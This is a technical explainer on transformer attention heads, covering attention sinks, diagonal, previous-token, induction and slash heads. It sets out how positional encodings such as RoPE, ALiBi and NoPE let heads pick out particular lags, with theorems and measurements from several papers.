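Suppose each token is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, which are perpendicular and equal in length. If different tokens' individual parts are unrelated, two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Let the head multiply whatever it reads by 0.5 before adding it to the residual stream. Diagonal attention makes each token 1.5 times as long and leaves the similarity at 0.5. Uniform attention over a long text averages out the individual parts, so it adds only to the shared part, and the similarity rises to 2.25/3.25 = 0.69. If the head multiplies by −0.5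 instead, uniform attention halves the shared part and the similarity falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.20.

Their theorem generalises this example. Let W be the combined value and output map, B the covariance of the differences between tokens (up to a constant factor), and β the strength of the residual connection. As attention moves from the diagonal towards uniform, their approximation of average similarity

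- rises if $\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW)>0$, which means that the head tends to reinforce differences between tokens;
- falls if $\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW)+\mathrm{tr}(BW^\top W)<0$, which means that it strongly opposes them.

They then replaced the learned attention matrices of LLaMA3-8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B with uniform ones and measured how similar the tokens were after a single attention step. They scaled up each head's update to the size of the whole layer's update, because a single head changes the residual stream very little. In LLaMA3-8B, the value and output maps made tokens less similar, but the learned attention offset this and left them slightly more similar than before the step. Uniform attention raised the similarity much further. Results were similar across models and on web text, Wikipedia and code, although the gap was smaller in GPT2-XL.

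Roughly half the heads met the condition for rising similarity, and few met the condition for falling similarity. This supports the claim that dense attention usually makes tokens more alike. However, the evidence covers only one step at a time and doesn't show whether the added similarity makes predictions worse. It also doesn't favor sinks over diagonal attention, because the comparison used diagonal attention as the case without mixing.

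### The cost of each pattern

Súkeník and colleagues explain the preference for sinks by the size of the weights each pattern needs. The query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ affect the logits through their product, $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$. In the simplest case, a sequence has T tokens after BOS, and all T + 1 vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The vectors can then serve as coordinate axes, so $W_{QK}$ is the table of logits, apart from scaling. For a chosen token to receive most of the attention after the softmax, its logit must exceed the others by a large number κ.

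A sink needs κ in every cell of the BOS column, while a diagonal needs κ in every cell of the main diagonal:

| | Sink | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero singular values of $W_{QK}$ | one, equal to $\kappa\sqrt{T+1}$ | T + 1, each equal to κ |
| Nuclear norm | $\kappa\sqrt{T+1}$ | $\kappa(T+1)$ |
| Nuclear norm for 5 tokens | 2.24κ | 5κ |
| Nuclear norm for 1,024 tokens | 32κ | 1,024κ |

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along different directions. Weight decay penalises the squared entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that training with such a penalty on two multiplied matrices amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of their product. For a given product, the smallest possible sum of squares is twice its nuclear norm.

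In the example with 1,024 tokens, all tokens can share one query coordinate for a sink, and only BOS needs a key. If each query is $\sqrt{\kappa/32}$ and the BOS key is $\sqrt{32\kappa}$, every logit for BOS is κ. The squared entries add up to 32κ for the queries and 32κ for the key, or 64κ in total. For a diagonal, each token needs its own coordinate, with a query and a key of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, so the total is 2,048κ. The two logit tables have the same number of nonzero entries, so a penalty on the entries of $W_{QK}$ would not favour either pattern.

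Weight decay of this kind is common. GPT-3 and the first two generations of LLaMA used a strength of 0.1, and Kobayashi and colleagues found signs of its effect on rank in LLaMA 2's weights. But the pressure toward low rank may be mild at ordinary settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that more decay lowers the rank of query-key matrices in OLMo-2-1B, while default decay leaves them close to full rank.

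Gu and colleagues found that moderate weight decay makes sinks more common but that sinks also form without it, which suggests that this penalty is one of several causes. A stricter test would also count diagonal heads at each level of weight decay, to see whether they become rarer as sinks become more common.

### When the diagonal's update is useful

The comparison so far covers only the attention weights, but a diagonal head also adds an update to each token's representation. If this update helps later layers, a model with a sink must produce it in the feed-forward network, which requires extra weights. An unhelpful update harms prediction, even when the diagonal pattern is easy to produce. The head cannot easily avoid this harm by changing its value matrix, because other tokens may use the same values.

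Súkeník and colleagues prove two theorems for cases where the update is useful. Theorem 7.1 uses a version of Guo's copying task. The correct output is twice the input for a dormant token, and the input plus the previous token for a copying token. In both the diagonal and the sink solution, copying tokens attend to the previous token. In the diagonal solution, dormant tokens attend to themselves, which doubles them without a feed-forward network. In the sink solution, dormant tokens attend to BOS, so the feed-forward network has to detect them and add the missing copy.

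The diagonal still requires larger weights in long texts. At position t, a dormant token must give position t a higher score than position t − 1, while a copying token must do the reverse. Let g(s) be the score a dormant token gives position s minus the score a copying token gives it. Then g must rise by at least a fixed amount from each position to the next. With absolute position vectors, g depends only on s, so these rises add up over the whole text, and the resulting range of scores is large enough to require large weights.

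The exact costs depend on the position vectors. If their number of dimensions grows with the logarithm of T, there are position vectors for which the minimum cost of a sink is at most proportional to log T, while the minimum cost of a diagonal is proportional to T. In trained single-block models with more than 100 tokens, the diagonal cost grew roughly as $T^{0.94}$ and the sink cost as $T^{0.09}$, so a text ten times as long would multiply the diagonal cost by about 8.7 and the sink cost by about 1.2.

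In Theorem 7.2, a copying token averages all earlier dormant tokens in its group of related tokens, instead of using the previous token. The last piece of a word might collect the earlier pieces in a similar way. Tokens in a group share a main direction and differ only by an individual part of relative length δ. A diagonal requires a token's score with itself to be higher than its scores with its near-duplicates, whereas a sink doesn't require separating these tokens. The available difference in score is proportional to δ², so for a diagonal the matrix must be 100 times as strong when δ = 0.1 as when δ = 1.

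The theorem says that a sink is cheaper if

$$\frac{12\kappa C}{\sqrt d}+5(r_\eta+C)\;<\;\frac{\kappa\,r_{\mathrm{eff}}}{\delta^2\sqrt d},$$

where C is the number of groups, d is the length of the hidden state, $r_\eta$ is the number of dimensions the individual parts span, and $r_{\mathrm{eff}}$ measures how evenly their differences fill those dimensions. The left side is an upper limit on the cost of a sink, and the right side is a lower limit on the cost of a diagonal. With κ = 10, three groups and both r values equal to 20, the limits are:

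| d | δ | Sink costs at most | Diagonal costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 151 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 151 | 80 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 121 | 313 |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | 121 | 78 |

The theorem shows that the sink has the lower cost in the first and third rows. In the other two, either pattern could have the lower true cost. The argument for sinks is weaker when hidden states are wider or when there are more distinct tokens.

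### Whether the argument carries over to RoPE

Both theorems assume absolute positions, but Llama and Gemma use RoPE. Súkeník and colleagues show that the query and key matrices can absorb RoPE's rotations without changing size. But the resulting matrices differ by position and must all come from one shared pair. Their paper leaves open a full cost comparison under this restriction.

The result may differ with RoPE. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with RoPE can produce a diagonal while a head with NoPE cannot, and trace one such head in Gemma 7B mainly to the fastest rotations. If all tokens have nearly the same query and key, the logit depends almost entirely on the lag, so the head can favour lag 0 without distinguishing between tokens. Near-duplicate tokens then don't prevent a diagonal. The scores in Theorem 7.1 also need not keep rising along the text, because the head can favour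 lag 0 for dormant tokens and lag 1 for copying tokens at every position.

Nearly constant queries and keys should also be easy to produce when tokens share a common direction, and Súkeník and colleagues found positive average similarity between tokens in every layer they measured. If the token vectors were at right angles to each other, the difficulty would still grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The rotation adds some difficulty too, since even the fastest pair only partly separates lag 0 from lag 1, so the queries and keys must be larger to produce the same gap. It is therefore plausible that a diagonal is only moderately harder to produce than a sink in a RoPE model, but this is an inference from the two papers that neither proves.

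The prevalence figures are inconclusive. Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1-8B both use RoPE, but the share of diagonal heads is about sixteen times as high in Gemma. GPT-2 medium, which uses absolute position embeddings, falls between them. A more direct test would compare the nuclear norms of $W_{QK}$ in the diagonal heads and sink heads of the same RoPE model.

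## Previous-token heads and the positional encodings that make them possible

A diagonal head brings in nothing from other positions. If the line in its attention matrix is shifted down one step, each token attends to the one just before it, and the head can add information about that earlier token to the current hidden state for later heads to use. The best-studied use is a circuit that continues repeated text.

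### The induction circuit

If the tokens so far are BOS A B C D A and the text is repeating itself, the next token should be B. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads in different layers make this prediction in small models without feed-forward networks.

The first is a previous-token head. At every position it attends at lag 1 and adds the identity of the previous token to the hidden state. The second is an induction head. It computes its keys from what the first head added and its queries from the tokens themselves, so its logit is high where the added identity matches the current token:

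| Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the final A |
|---|---|---|
| A | preceded by BOS | no |
| B | preceded by A | yes |
| C | preceded by B | no |
| D | preceded by C | no |
| A | preceded by D | no |

The final A therefore attends to B, three positions back. The induction head's value and output matrices copy the identity of B, which makes B more likely as the next token. If the text contains no earlier match, the head attends to the first token.

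Of the two heads, only the previous-token head attends at a fixed lag. The induction head's lag depends on how far back the match is, so adding 297 tokens between D and the final A would increase it to 300. A first-layer head cannot perform induction alone, because the key at B would have to depend on the token before B, and a first-layer key depends only on its own token and position.

Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head if the residual stream contains position vectors. An earlier head can find the first A and copy its position vector to the final A. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. This method needs no previous-token head, but it doesn't work with RoPE, which adds no position vectors to the residual stream.

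Researchers have often seen heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back. One possible reason is that two previous-token heads in successive layers can already move information forward two positions. The first copies it from position i − 2 to i − 1, and the second from i − 1 to i. However, work on slash heads shows that some heads do attend to tokens much further back.

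### Evidence that the previous-token step matters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one and raise that token's probability. The researchers studied 34 models to find out how much of in-context learning these heads explain. They define in-context learning as the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer, and measure it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

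In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the key before it:

$$k_j'=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

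Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The change supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to add. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that the one-step shift is what ordinary one-layer models lack.

Small models without feed-forward networks lost almost all of their in-context learning when their induction heads were removed. Olsson and colleagues did not have this kind of experiment for the largest models and relied mainly on timing. They point out that both changes could result from something else the model learns at that stage, such as how to combine heads across layers.

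Few heads in a large model are induction heads. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B give an average weight of at least 0.3 to the token that induction would predict, and some reach 0.98. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe another type of induction head, which copies whole words by attending to the last token of a multi-token word. When they removed the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly, so exact copying depends on those heads, but other kinds of copying may not.

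### Selecting a lag with position vectors and biases

To attend to the previous token whatever the tokens are, a head needs logits that peak at lag 1. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes encodings by what they change: the input, the score of a pair of tokens, or the geometry of queries and keys. The following table gives examples of how position can contribute to the logit at the first few lags:

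| Encoding and setting | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative bias, one entry set to 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Sinusoidal or RoPE, one fast pair of strength 20 | 10.8 | 20 | 10.8 | −8.3 | −19.8 |
| NoPE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With absolute embeddings, the input to the first layer is the sum of a token vector $x_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. The score then has four terms:

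$$(x_i+p_i)^\top W_{QK}(x_j+p_j)=x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j+x_i^\top W_{QK}p_j+p_i^\top W_{QK}x_j+p_i^\top W_{QK}p_j .$$

Only the last term depends on position alone. In a sinusoidal embedding, a pair of coordinates that rotates by an angle g per position gives $p_i\cdot p_j=\cos(g(i-j))$, which is largest at lag 0. Elhage and colleagues note that shifting such a vector by one position rotates it. The query and key matrices can therefore rotate the query's position vector back by one step, which changes the term to $\cos(g(i-j-1))$ and moves the peak to lag 1. Other rotations can move the peak to other lags. Learned position vectors can work the same way if training makes them roughly sinusoidal.

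Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) show with a minimal example in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that learned position vectors fail beyond the training length. They trained single-head models to copy the token a fixed number of steps before the last one, using sequences of 8 to 16 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 20. When the target was the token immediately before the last one, the model with learned position vectors had 100% accuracy at the training lengths but only about 7% on longer sequences, where guessing gives 5%. Training never usefully changes the vectors beyond position 16, so the head kept attending to a position within the familiar range. With RoPE, accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens.

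A learned relative bias is the most direct way to select a short lag. If the bias for lag 1 is 10 and all other logits are 0, the previous token receives 96% of the attention in a row of 1,000 tokens. The T5 bias alone cannot select lag 300, because all lags beyond 128 share one bias value. In Singh's experiments, the T5-style bias worked at every lag tested, but its accuracy fell faster with length than RoPE's.

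ALiBi's penalty alone cannot produce a previous-token head. If attention scores differ only by the penalty, a slope of m gives the token Δ positions back a share $(1-e^{-m})e^{-m\Delta}$ of the attention in a long row. The current token always receives the most, and the previous token never receives more than a quarter. The queries and keys must therefore give each token a low score with itself, which is possible because the query contains the current token's identity.

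Singh and colleagues found that a model with ALiBi could learn to copy from lag 1 with about 97% accuracy, but reached only 11% to 13% at lag 2. To attend two steps back, the head would also have to exclude the previous token, and in a one-layer model the query contains no information about that token. The head attended to lag 1 instead. Deeper models could get around this limit by combining heads.

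Both kinds of bias keep the positional part of the logit separate from the content part. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the bias multiplies each token's weight by a factor that depends only on its lag. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this factor to describe the positional behaviour of a head. It notes that RoPE does not separate position and content as cleanly. A RoPE head could give one token more weight than another at even positions and less at odd positions.

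### Why NoPE fails in a single head

In their study of RoPE, Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without positional encoding cannot produce a diagonal or previous-token pattern. Under their strict definition, a head can produce a pattern only if, for any maximum length N and any small error ε, it can give the chosen token more than 1 − ε of the attention in every row up to N.

One repeated token is enough for the proof. In the sequence BOS, x, x, both copies of x have the same key, so the last token gives them equal attention. BOS also receives some attention, so each copy gets less than half of the total.

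The problem also affects texts without repeats. In the first layer of a NoPE model, a logit depends only on the two tokens. In "old black cat" and "black old cat", "cat" gives "black" the same weight, although "black" is the previous token only in the first phrase. A head could learn that "black" often comes before "cat", but it would then be responding to content rather than position.

The proof assumes identical tokens have identical hidden states. This holds in the first layer of a NoPE model, but the causal mask can make repeated tokens differ in later layers. Barbero and colleagues therefore limit the result to a head in isolation and don't claim that a whole NoPE transformer cannot attend to the previous token. The result does mean that a NoPE model cannot have the kind of first-layer head they found in Gemma 7B.

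### How RoPE selects the previous token

RoPE allows a simple previous-token head. In Barbero and colleagues' construction, all tokens share one key and one query, and the query is the key rotated back by one step in each pair of coordinates. RoPE outperformed ALiBi in later comparisons, according to *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026).

RoPE then turns the key at position i − 1 by i − 1 steps. It turns the query at position i by i steps, but this query started one step behind, so the two arrows line up exactly. If $a_r$ is the product of the query's and the key's lengths in pair r, the score at lag Δ is

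$$s(\Delta)=\sum_r a_r\cos\big(g_r(\Delta-1)\big).$$

At lag 1 every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. At any other lag the score is lower, because a nonzero whole number of steps never adds up to complete circles. Making the queries and keys longer widens this gap, so for any fixed text length the weight on the previous token can be made arbitrarily close to 1. This proves Theorem 5.3 for previous-token heads. For a diagonal head, the queries and keys are equal.

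Turning the query back by Δ* steps instead of one moves the peak to lag Δ*. This is the idea behind Proposition 3.1, the result that RoPE can favour any chosen lag. For example, a head could always attend 300 tokens back.

The fastest pairs are the most useful because their alignment changes the most from one token to the next. To make the previous token's score exceed its neighbours' by 10, before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, a single pair needs the following strength:

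| Rotation per token | Cosine one step from the peak | Required strength $a_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radian | 0.54 | 22 |
| 0.1 radian | 0.995 | 2,000 |
| 0.0001 radian | 0.999999995 | 2 billion |

The fastest pair alone cannot single out one position in a long text, because it returns almost to its starting angle after 44 tokens. In a head with 256 coordinates, the second-fastest pair turns by 0.93 radians per token. At 44 tokens from the peak, the cosine is almost exactly 1 for the fastest pair but −0.99 for the second-fastest, so the two pairs together distinguish that position from the peak. A head can use several fast pairs to produce a single peak.

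Real queries and keys vary from token to token, but sharing a large component across tokens is enough. In Singh and colleagues' RoPE models, the shared component accounted for 80% to 86% of the squared length of queries and keys for lags 2 and 3, compared with 1.6% for vectors with no shared direction. The average query was also rotated relative to the average key by roughly the predicted amount. The paper that introduced slash heads reports a similar regularity at larger lags, where queries and keys are nearly rank-one.

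RoPE makes the simple construction possible, but training does not necessarily produce it. At lag 1, the trained models used a different solution. Their average queries and keys favoured lag 0, but a content-dependent part of the score reduced each token's attention to itself.

Like any line in an attention matrix, a peak at the right lag weakens as the text gets longer. Singh and colleagues' fitted curve for lag 3 implies that the target's weight falls to about 0.69 at 48 tokens, although the peak stays at that lag.

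### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues used ten Shakespeare quotations to measure how much of the length of Gemma 7B's queries and keys lies in each rotating pair, and found that most of it was in the slow pairs. The first and last layers used the fast pairs more, especially two heads in the first layer, a diagonal head and a previous-token head. The length of the value vectors wasn't concentrated in the slow pairs, which makes sense because RoPE doesn't rotate values. A diagonal head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B also relied on fast pairs.

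Barbero and colleagues then tested whether Gemma's heads use their construction. The logit for a given query and key is largest when the two are perfectly aligned, where it equals the product of their lengths divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. On a short sequence, the logits for tokens attending to themselves reached roughly 70% to 90% of this maximum in two diagonal heads. In the previous-token head, the logits at lag 1 reached only 18% to 45%. They suggest that alignment is harder here because the head must learn a different turn for each pair.

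The previous-token head doesn't need perfect alignment, however. On that sequence, the previous token's logit was at least 10 higher than the current token's, so the previous token received more than 20,000 times as much attention.

The head seems to do more than the construction requires. No pair turns faster than 1 radian per token, so in the exact construction the score at lag 0 must be at least 54% of the score at lag 1. In Gemma's head it was less than 25% for all seven tokens after BOS. Singh's models reduced attention to the current token at lag 1, and Gemma's head may do something similar. Differences in key length between tokens could explain part of the gap, and one short sequence is not enough evidence to tell.

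### Whether RoPE weakens attention with distance

Some heads give the previous token far more attention than the current one, which would be hard to explain if RoPE always weakened attention with distance. Barbero and colleagues argue that the usual demonstration of this decay, by Su and colleagues, depends on starting with a query and key that are already aligned, so that any rotation can only reduce their dot product. A pair that starts out misaligned can become more aligned as the distance between the tokens grows.

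Besides drawing independent vectors for each position, Barbero and colleagues repeated one random query and one random key along the whole sequence. The scores again showed no clear decay. Decay therefore requires the query and key to start out aligned, in addition to being constant.

Researchers usually explain Llama 3's larger base by saying that it makes attention decay more slowly. Barbero and colleagues argue instead that it keeps the slow pairs, which heads use to recognise content at any distance, from rotating too far. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair completes about two full circles over a text of 128,000 tokens, so a matching query and key would point in opposite directions at some distances. A base of 500,000 reduces that rotation to about a quarter of a radian.

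The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. It uses both fast and slow pairs. The fast pairs help it detect an apostrophe at lag 1. One slow pair, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, separates BOS from the other tokens. In this pair, the dot product of a typical query is about +25 with the BOS key and about −86 with an ordinary key. The pair turns by about a quarter of a circle over Gemma's full context of 8,000 tokens, so the distinction is fairly stable.

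The final logits are about 7 for an apostrophe at lag 1 and 2 for BOS, which would give the apostrophe more than 99% of the attention divided between the two. This head therefore depends on both content and position.

Using slowly rotating pairs only delays the problem. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair cannot reliably attend to a chosen token by its content in a sufficiently long text. Their proof covers only heads with one pair, so it does not show at what length a real head with many pairs would fail.

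### Rotating only some coordinates

If slow pairs work best when they hardly rotate, stopping their rotation completely should do no harm. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs. They trained models with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma design on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instruction data:

| Encoding | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on FlanV2 |
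|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 25% of pairs rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest 75% of pairs rotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% of pairs rotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Rotating the fastest 25% of pairs recovers most of RoPE's advantage over NoPE. Rotating the fastest 75% gives the lowest perplexity on both datasets, but on FlanV2 the improvement over full RoPE is less than 0.001. These results support the claim that the slowest rotations are unnecessary at a context length of about 8,000 tokens.

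The role of the fastest rotations is less clear. Removing the fastest quarter leaves no pair that turns faster than about 0.1 radians per token. A previous-token head would then need about 90 times the strength in its fastest remaining pair, yet perplexity on Wikipedia hardly changed. Models may have other ways to attend locally, or average perplexity may not depend much on a few very sharp heads. Counting the previous-token heads in each model would help distinguish them.

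*AdaRoPE* (2026) describes NoPE and partial RoPE as special cases of RoPE in which all or some of the frequencies are zero. According to *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026), GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia use partial RoPE, rotating only 25% of each head's coordinates, though earlier work had not systematically studied how this choice affects training. Rotating 25% is enough for a strong previous-token head, since Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, reports one in Pythia-410M with a previous-token score of 0.95.

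Some models omit positional encoding from whole layers. The NoPE result would apply directly to these models only if the first layer were among those without it, because later layers receive hidden states that already depend on word order. An induction head could work in a layer without rotation because it matches content at any distance, while the previous-token head that supports it could be in an earlier layer with rotation. This arrangement is still only a prediction from the theory for single heads.

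### Previous-token heads in seven models

Li mainly asks whether the positional encoding has a detectable effect on the weights of previous-token heads. The study examines the matrix $W_{QK}$ before any RoPE rotation. If this matrix is symmetric, swapping two hidden states doesn't change their score. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, which describe stretching, while complex eigenvalues indicate rotation. Li measures the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues as a share of their total size. This share is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 0.84 for a rotation by 1 radian in a plane.

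Li ranked all the heads in each model by this share and then looked up the five strongest previous-token heads:

| Model | Encoding | Median percentile of the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410M | RoPE on 25% of coordinates | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on 25% of coordinates | 85 |
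| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all coordinates | 79 |

The RoPE models are completely separate from the others. Li explains that with absolute embeddings, a head can match the vectors of neighbouring positions, which is similar to matching content. ALiBi adds its distance preference outside the queries and keys, so they need no rotational structure. Random assignment would produce this separation among the seven models with a probability of 1 in 35, but only one of them uses ALiBi and only one applies RoPE to all coordinates.

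Random matrices have a share of about 0.61, and the previous-token heads in RoPE models stayed near this value while the median head fell to between 0.40 and 0.45. Their high percentile therefore does not mean that training created an unusual amount of rotation. Barbero and colleagues' construction would not produce a high share either, because if every query and key were exactly constant, $W_{QK}$ would have only one nonzero eigenvalue, and it would be real. The share may stay near the random value because a previous-token head needs only the component shared by all tokens, so training does little to change the rest of its matrix.

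An intervention gives more direct evidence that these heads use RoPE's rotations. The score from each rotating pair can be written as a cosine term, which is the same for lags Δ and −Δ, and a sine term, which distinguishes backward from forward. Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time and measured the loss on an induction task. The largest increase came from the strongest previous-token head in both Pythia models and from the second strongest in Llama:

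| Model | Induction loss before | Induction loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The paper's abstract describes this as eliminating induction, which is too strong. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the altered models still predicted far better than chance. Removing the sine terms from other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect, perhaps because several heads do the same job.

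The link between previous-token heads and induction heads is also visible in the weights. Li compared what each earlier head writes with what an induction head's query-key matrix reads. In GPT-2, the same previous-token head ranked first for all three induction heads tested. In Pythia-410M, one previous-token head also ranked first for three induction heads.

In training records from two Pythia models, the score of the eventual previous-token head jumped from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction followed within the same period of 1 to 4 billion tokens. The rotational trace appeared along with the behaviour, and Li could not reliably use it to predict which head would become a previous-token head.

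Finally, Li trained two-layer models from scratch with penalties that blocked particular solutions. The task gave each sequence its own random rule for which token follows which, so the model had to learn the rule from earlier examples in the sequence. Each condition used five training runs:

| Encoding | Restriction | Average delay in forming the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | None | Formed after 600 steps |
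| Learned absolute | $W_{QK}$ symmetric | 2.9 times as long |
| RoPE | None | Formed after 940 steps |
| RoPE | $W_{QK}$ symmetric | 1.7 times as long |
| RoPE | Sine terms removed | 1.4 times as long |

Every model eventually learned the task and developed strong previous-token and induction heads. With RoPE, a head with a symmetric $W_{QK}$ could still tell earlier positions from later ones because the sine terms remained. When Li removed these terms instead, the model learned a combination of cosines that peaked at lag 1. This combination is equally high for the next token, but the causal mask prevents the head from attending to it.

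## Slash heads: definition, evidence and explanation

A head with RoPE can, in principle, favour any lag. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (January 2026, later at ICML), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues looked for heads that favour a particular lag. They found many at lags 0 and 1, fewer at lags 2 to 4, and faint lines at lags of hundreds or thousands of tokens. They argue that the queries and keys in these heads hardly change from token to token, so RoPE's rotations determine where the attention goes.

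### The average slash score

The score for a lag is the mean of all the weights on one line parallel to the diagonal, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{average slash score}(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{1}{T-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{T}A_{i,\,i-\Delta}\right]$$

Here T is the number of tokens in prompt P. A head counts as a slash head at lag Δ if its score reaches a chosen threshold κ.

In the five-token matrix with the sink, four cells have lag 1, with weights of 0.89, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.20. The score at lag 1 is therefore 0.32, although the head has no previous-token line. Most of that score comes from "The" attending to BOS, which is a sink and is also one token back. To avoid such cases, Cheng and colleagues leave out all attention involving positions 1 to 4.

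In long prompts, excluding the four early positions matters mainly at long lags. Each of them supplies only one cell to each line, so in a prompt of 6,000 tokens they could add at most 4/5,999, or about 0.0007, to the score at lag 1. The line at lag 5,000 has only 1,000 cells, so they could add up to 0.004 to its score.

Cheng and colleagues measured Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which all use RoPE. They took 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long texts, and cut each to 6,000 tokens. With a threshold of 0.1, their lists contain these numbers of heads:

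| Lag | Gemma-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 61 | 23 |
| 1 | 39 | 50 | 86 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 43 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The same head can qualify at several lags. Only 11 heads in the three models qualify at lag 3 or 4, and all but one of them also qualify at lag 2. For example, head 1 in layer 0 of Gemma (both numbered from 0) scores 0.302 at lag 2, 0.197 at lag 3 and 0.101 at lag 4. Its attention forms a band that fades with distance rather than a single sharp line.

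The exception is head 0 in layer 1 of Qwen, which scores 0.174 at lag 4, less at lag 3, and below 0.1 at lags 1 and 2. It might score higher at lag 5, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure lags from 5 to 499 because they thought semantic relations between nearby tokens would make positional lines hard to isolate in this range. Their lists would therefore omit a head that always attended 10 or 100 tokens back.

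### The random-token test

If a head attends by position alone, it should draw the same line on meaningless text. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens, giving every token in the vocabulary the same chance at each position. The table gives the scores of the strongest head at each lag, first on LongBench and then on random tokens:

| Lag | Gemma-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
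|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.961 → 0.991 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.904 → 0.999 | 0.560 → 0.656 | 0.699 → 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.302 → 0.352 | 0.180 → 0.160 | 0.297 → 0.327 |
| 3 | 0.197 → 0.172 | 0.159 → 0.125 | 0.161 → 0.121 |
| 4 | 0.101 → 0.072 | 0.109 → 0.080 | 0.174 → 0.205 |

Most slash heads kept at least half of their LongBench score, so they would still qualify with a threshold of 0.05. The test supports the claim that trained heads don't need meaningful text to produce the pattern. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the model architecture, but that broader claim would require a comparison with untrained models.

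Content still affects how strong the lines are. Head 20 in layer 1 of Llama3 gives the previous token 33% of its attention on real text and 75% on random tokens. Head 3 in layer 13 of Gemma shows almost the same change. Real text seems to contain other tokens that draw some of these heads' attention away from the previous one.

The test is also less informative at lag 0. A head could attend to the current token because the token's content matches itself, without using position. Such a head would do well on random tokens, since a prompt of 6,000 tokens drawn from Qwen's vocabulary of about 150,000 contains few repeats that could draw attention away from the current token.

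### Nearly constant queries and keys

To find out what produces the lines, Cheng and colleagues examined each head's queries and keys before RoPE rotates them. They stacked the queries for all tokens in a prompt into a matrix, computed its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and measured the share of the first:

$$r_1=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_\ell \sigma_\ell^2}.$$

If $r_1$ is 1, the matrix has rank one and all the queries lie along a single line. They also counted how many directions it takes to cover 95% of the total squared length. They did the same for the keys and for the hidden states from which the head computes both:

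| Head | Lag | Score | Queries: $r_1$ (directions) | Keys: $r_1$ (directions) | Hidden states: $r_1$ (directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 0 head 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.888 (2) | 0.942 (2) | 0.343 (180) |
| Llama3, layer 14 head 26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.965 (1) | 0.788 (23) | 0.271 (400) |
| Qwen, layer 19 head 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.982 (1) | 0.952 (1) | 0.232 (374) |
| Qwen, layer 18 head 7 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.986 (1) | 0.703 (26) | 0.215 (419) |
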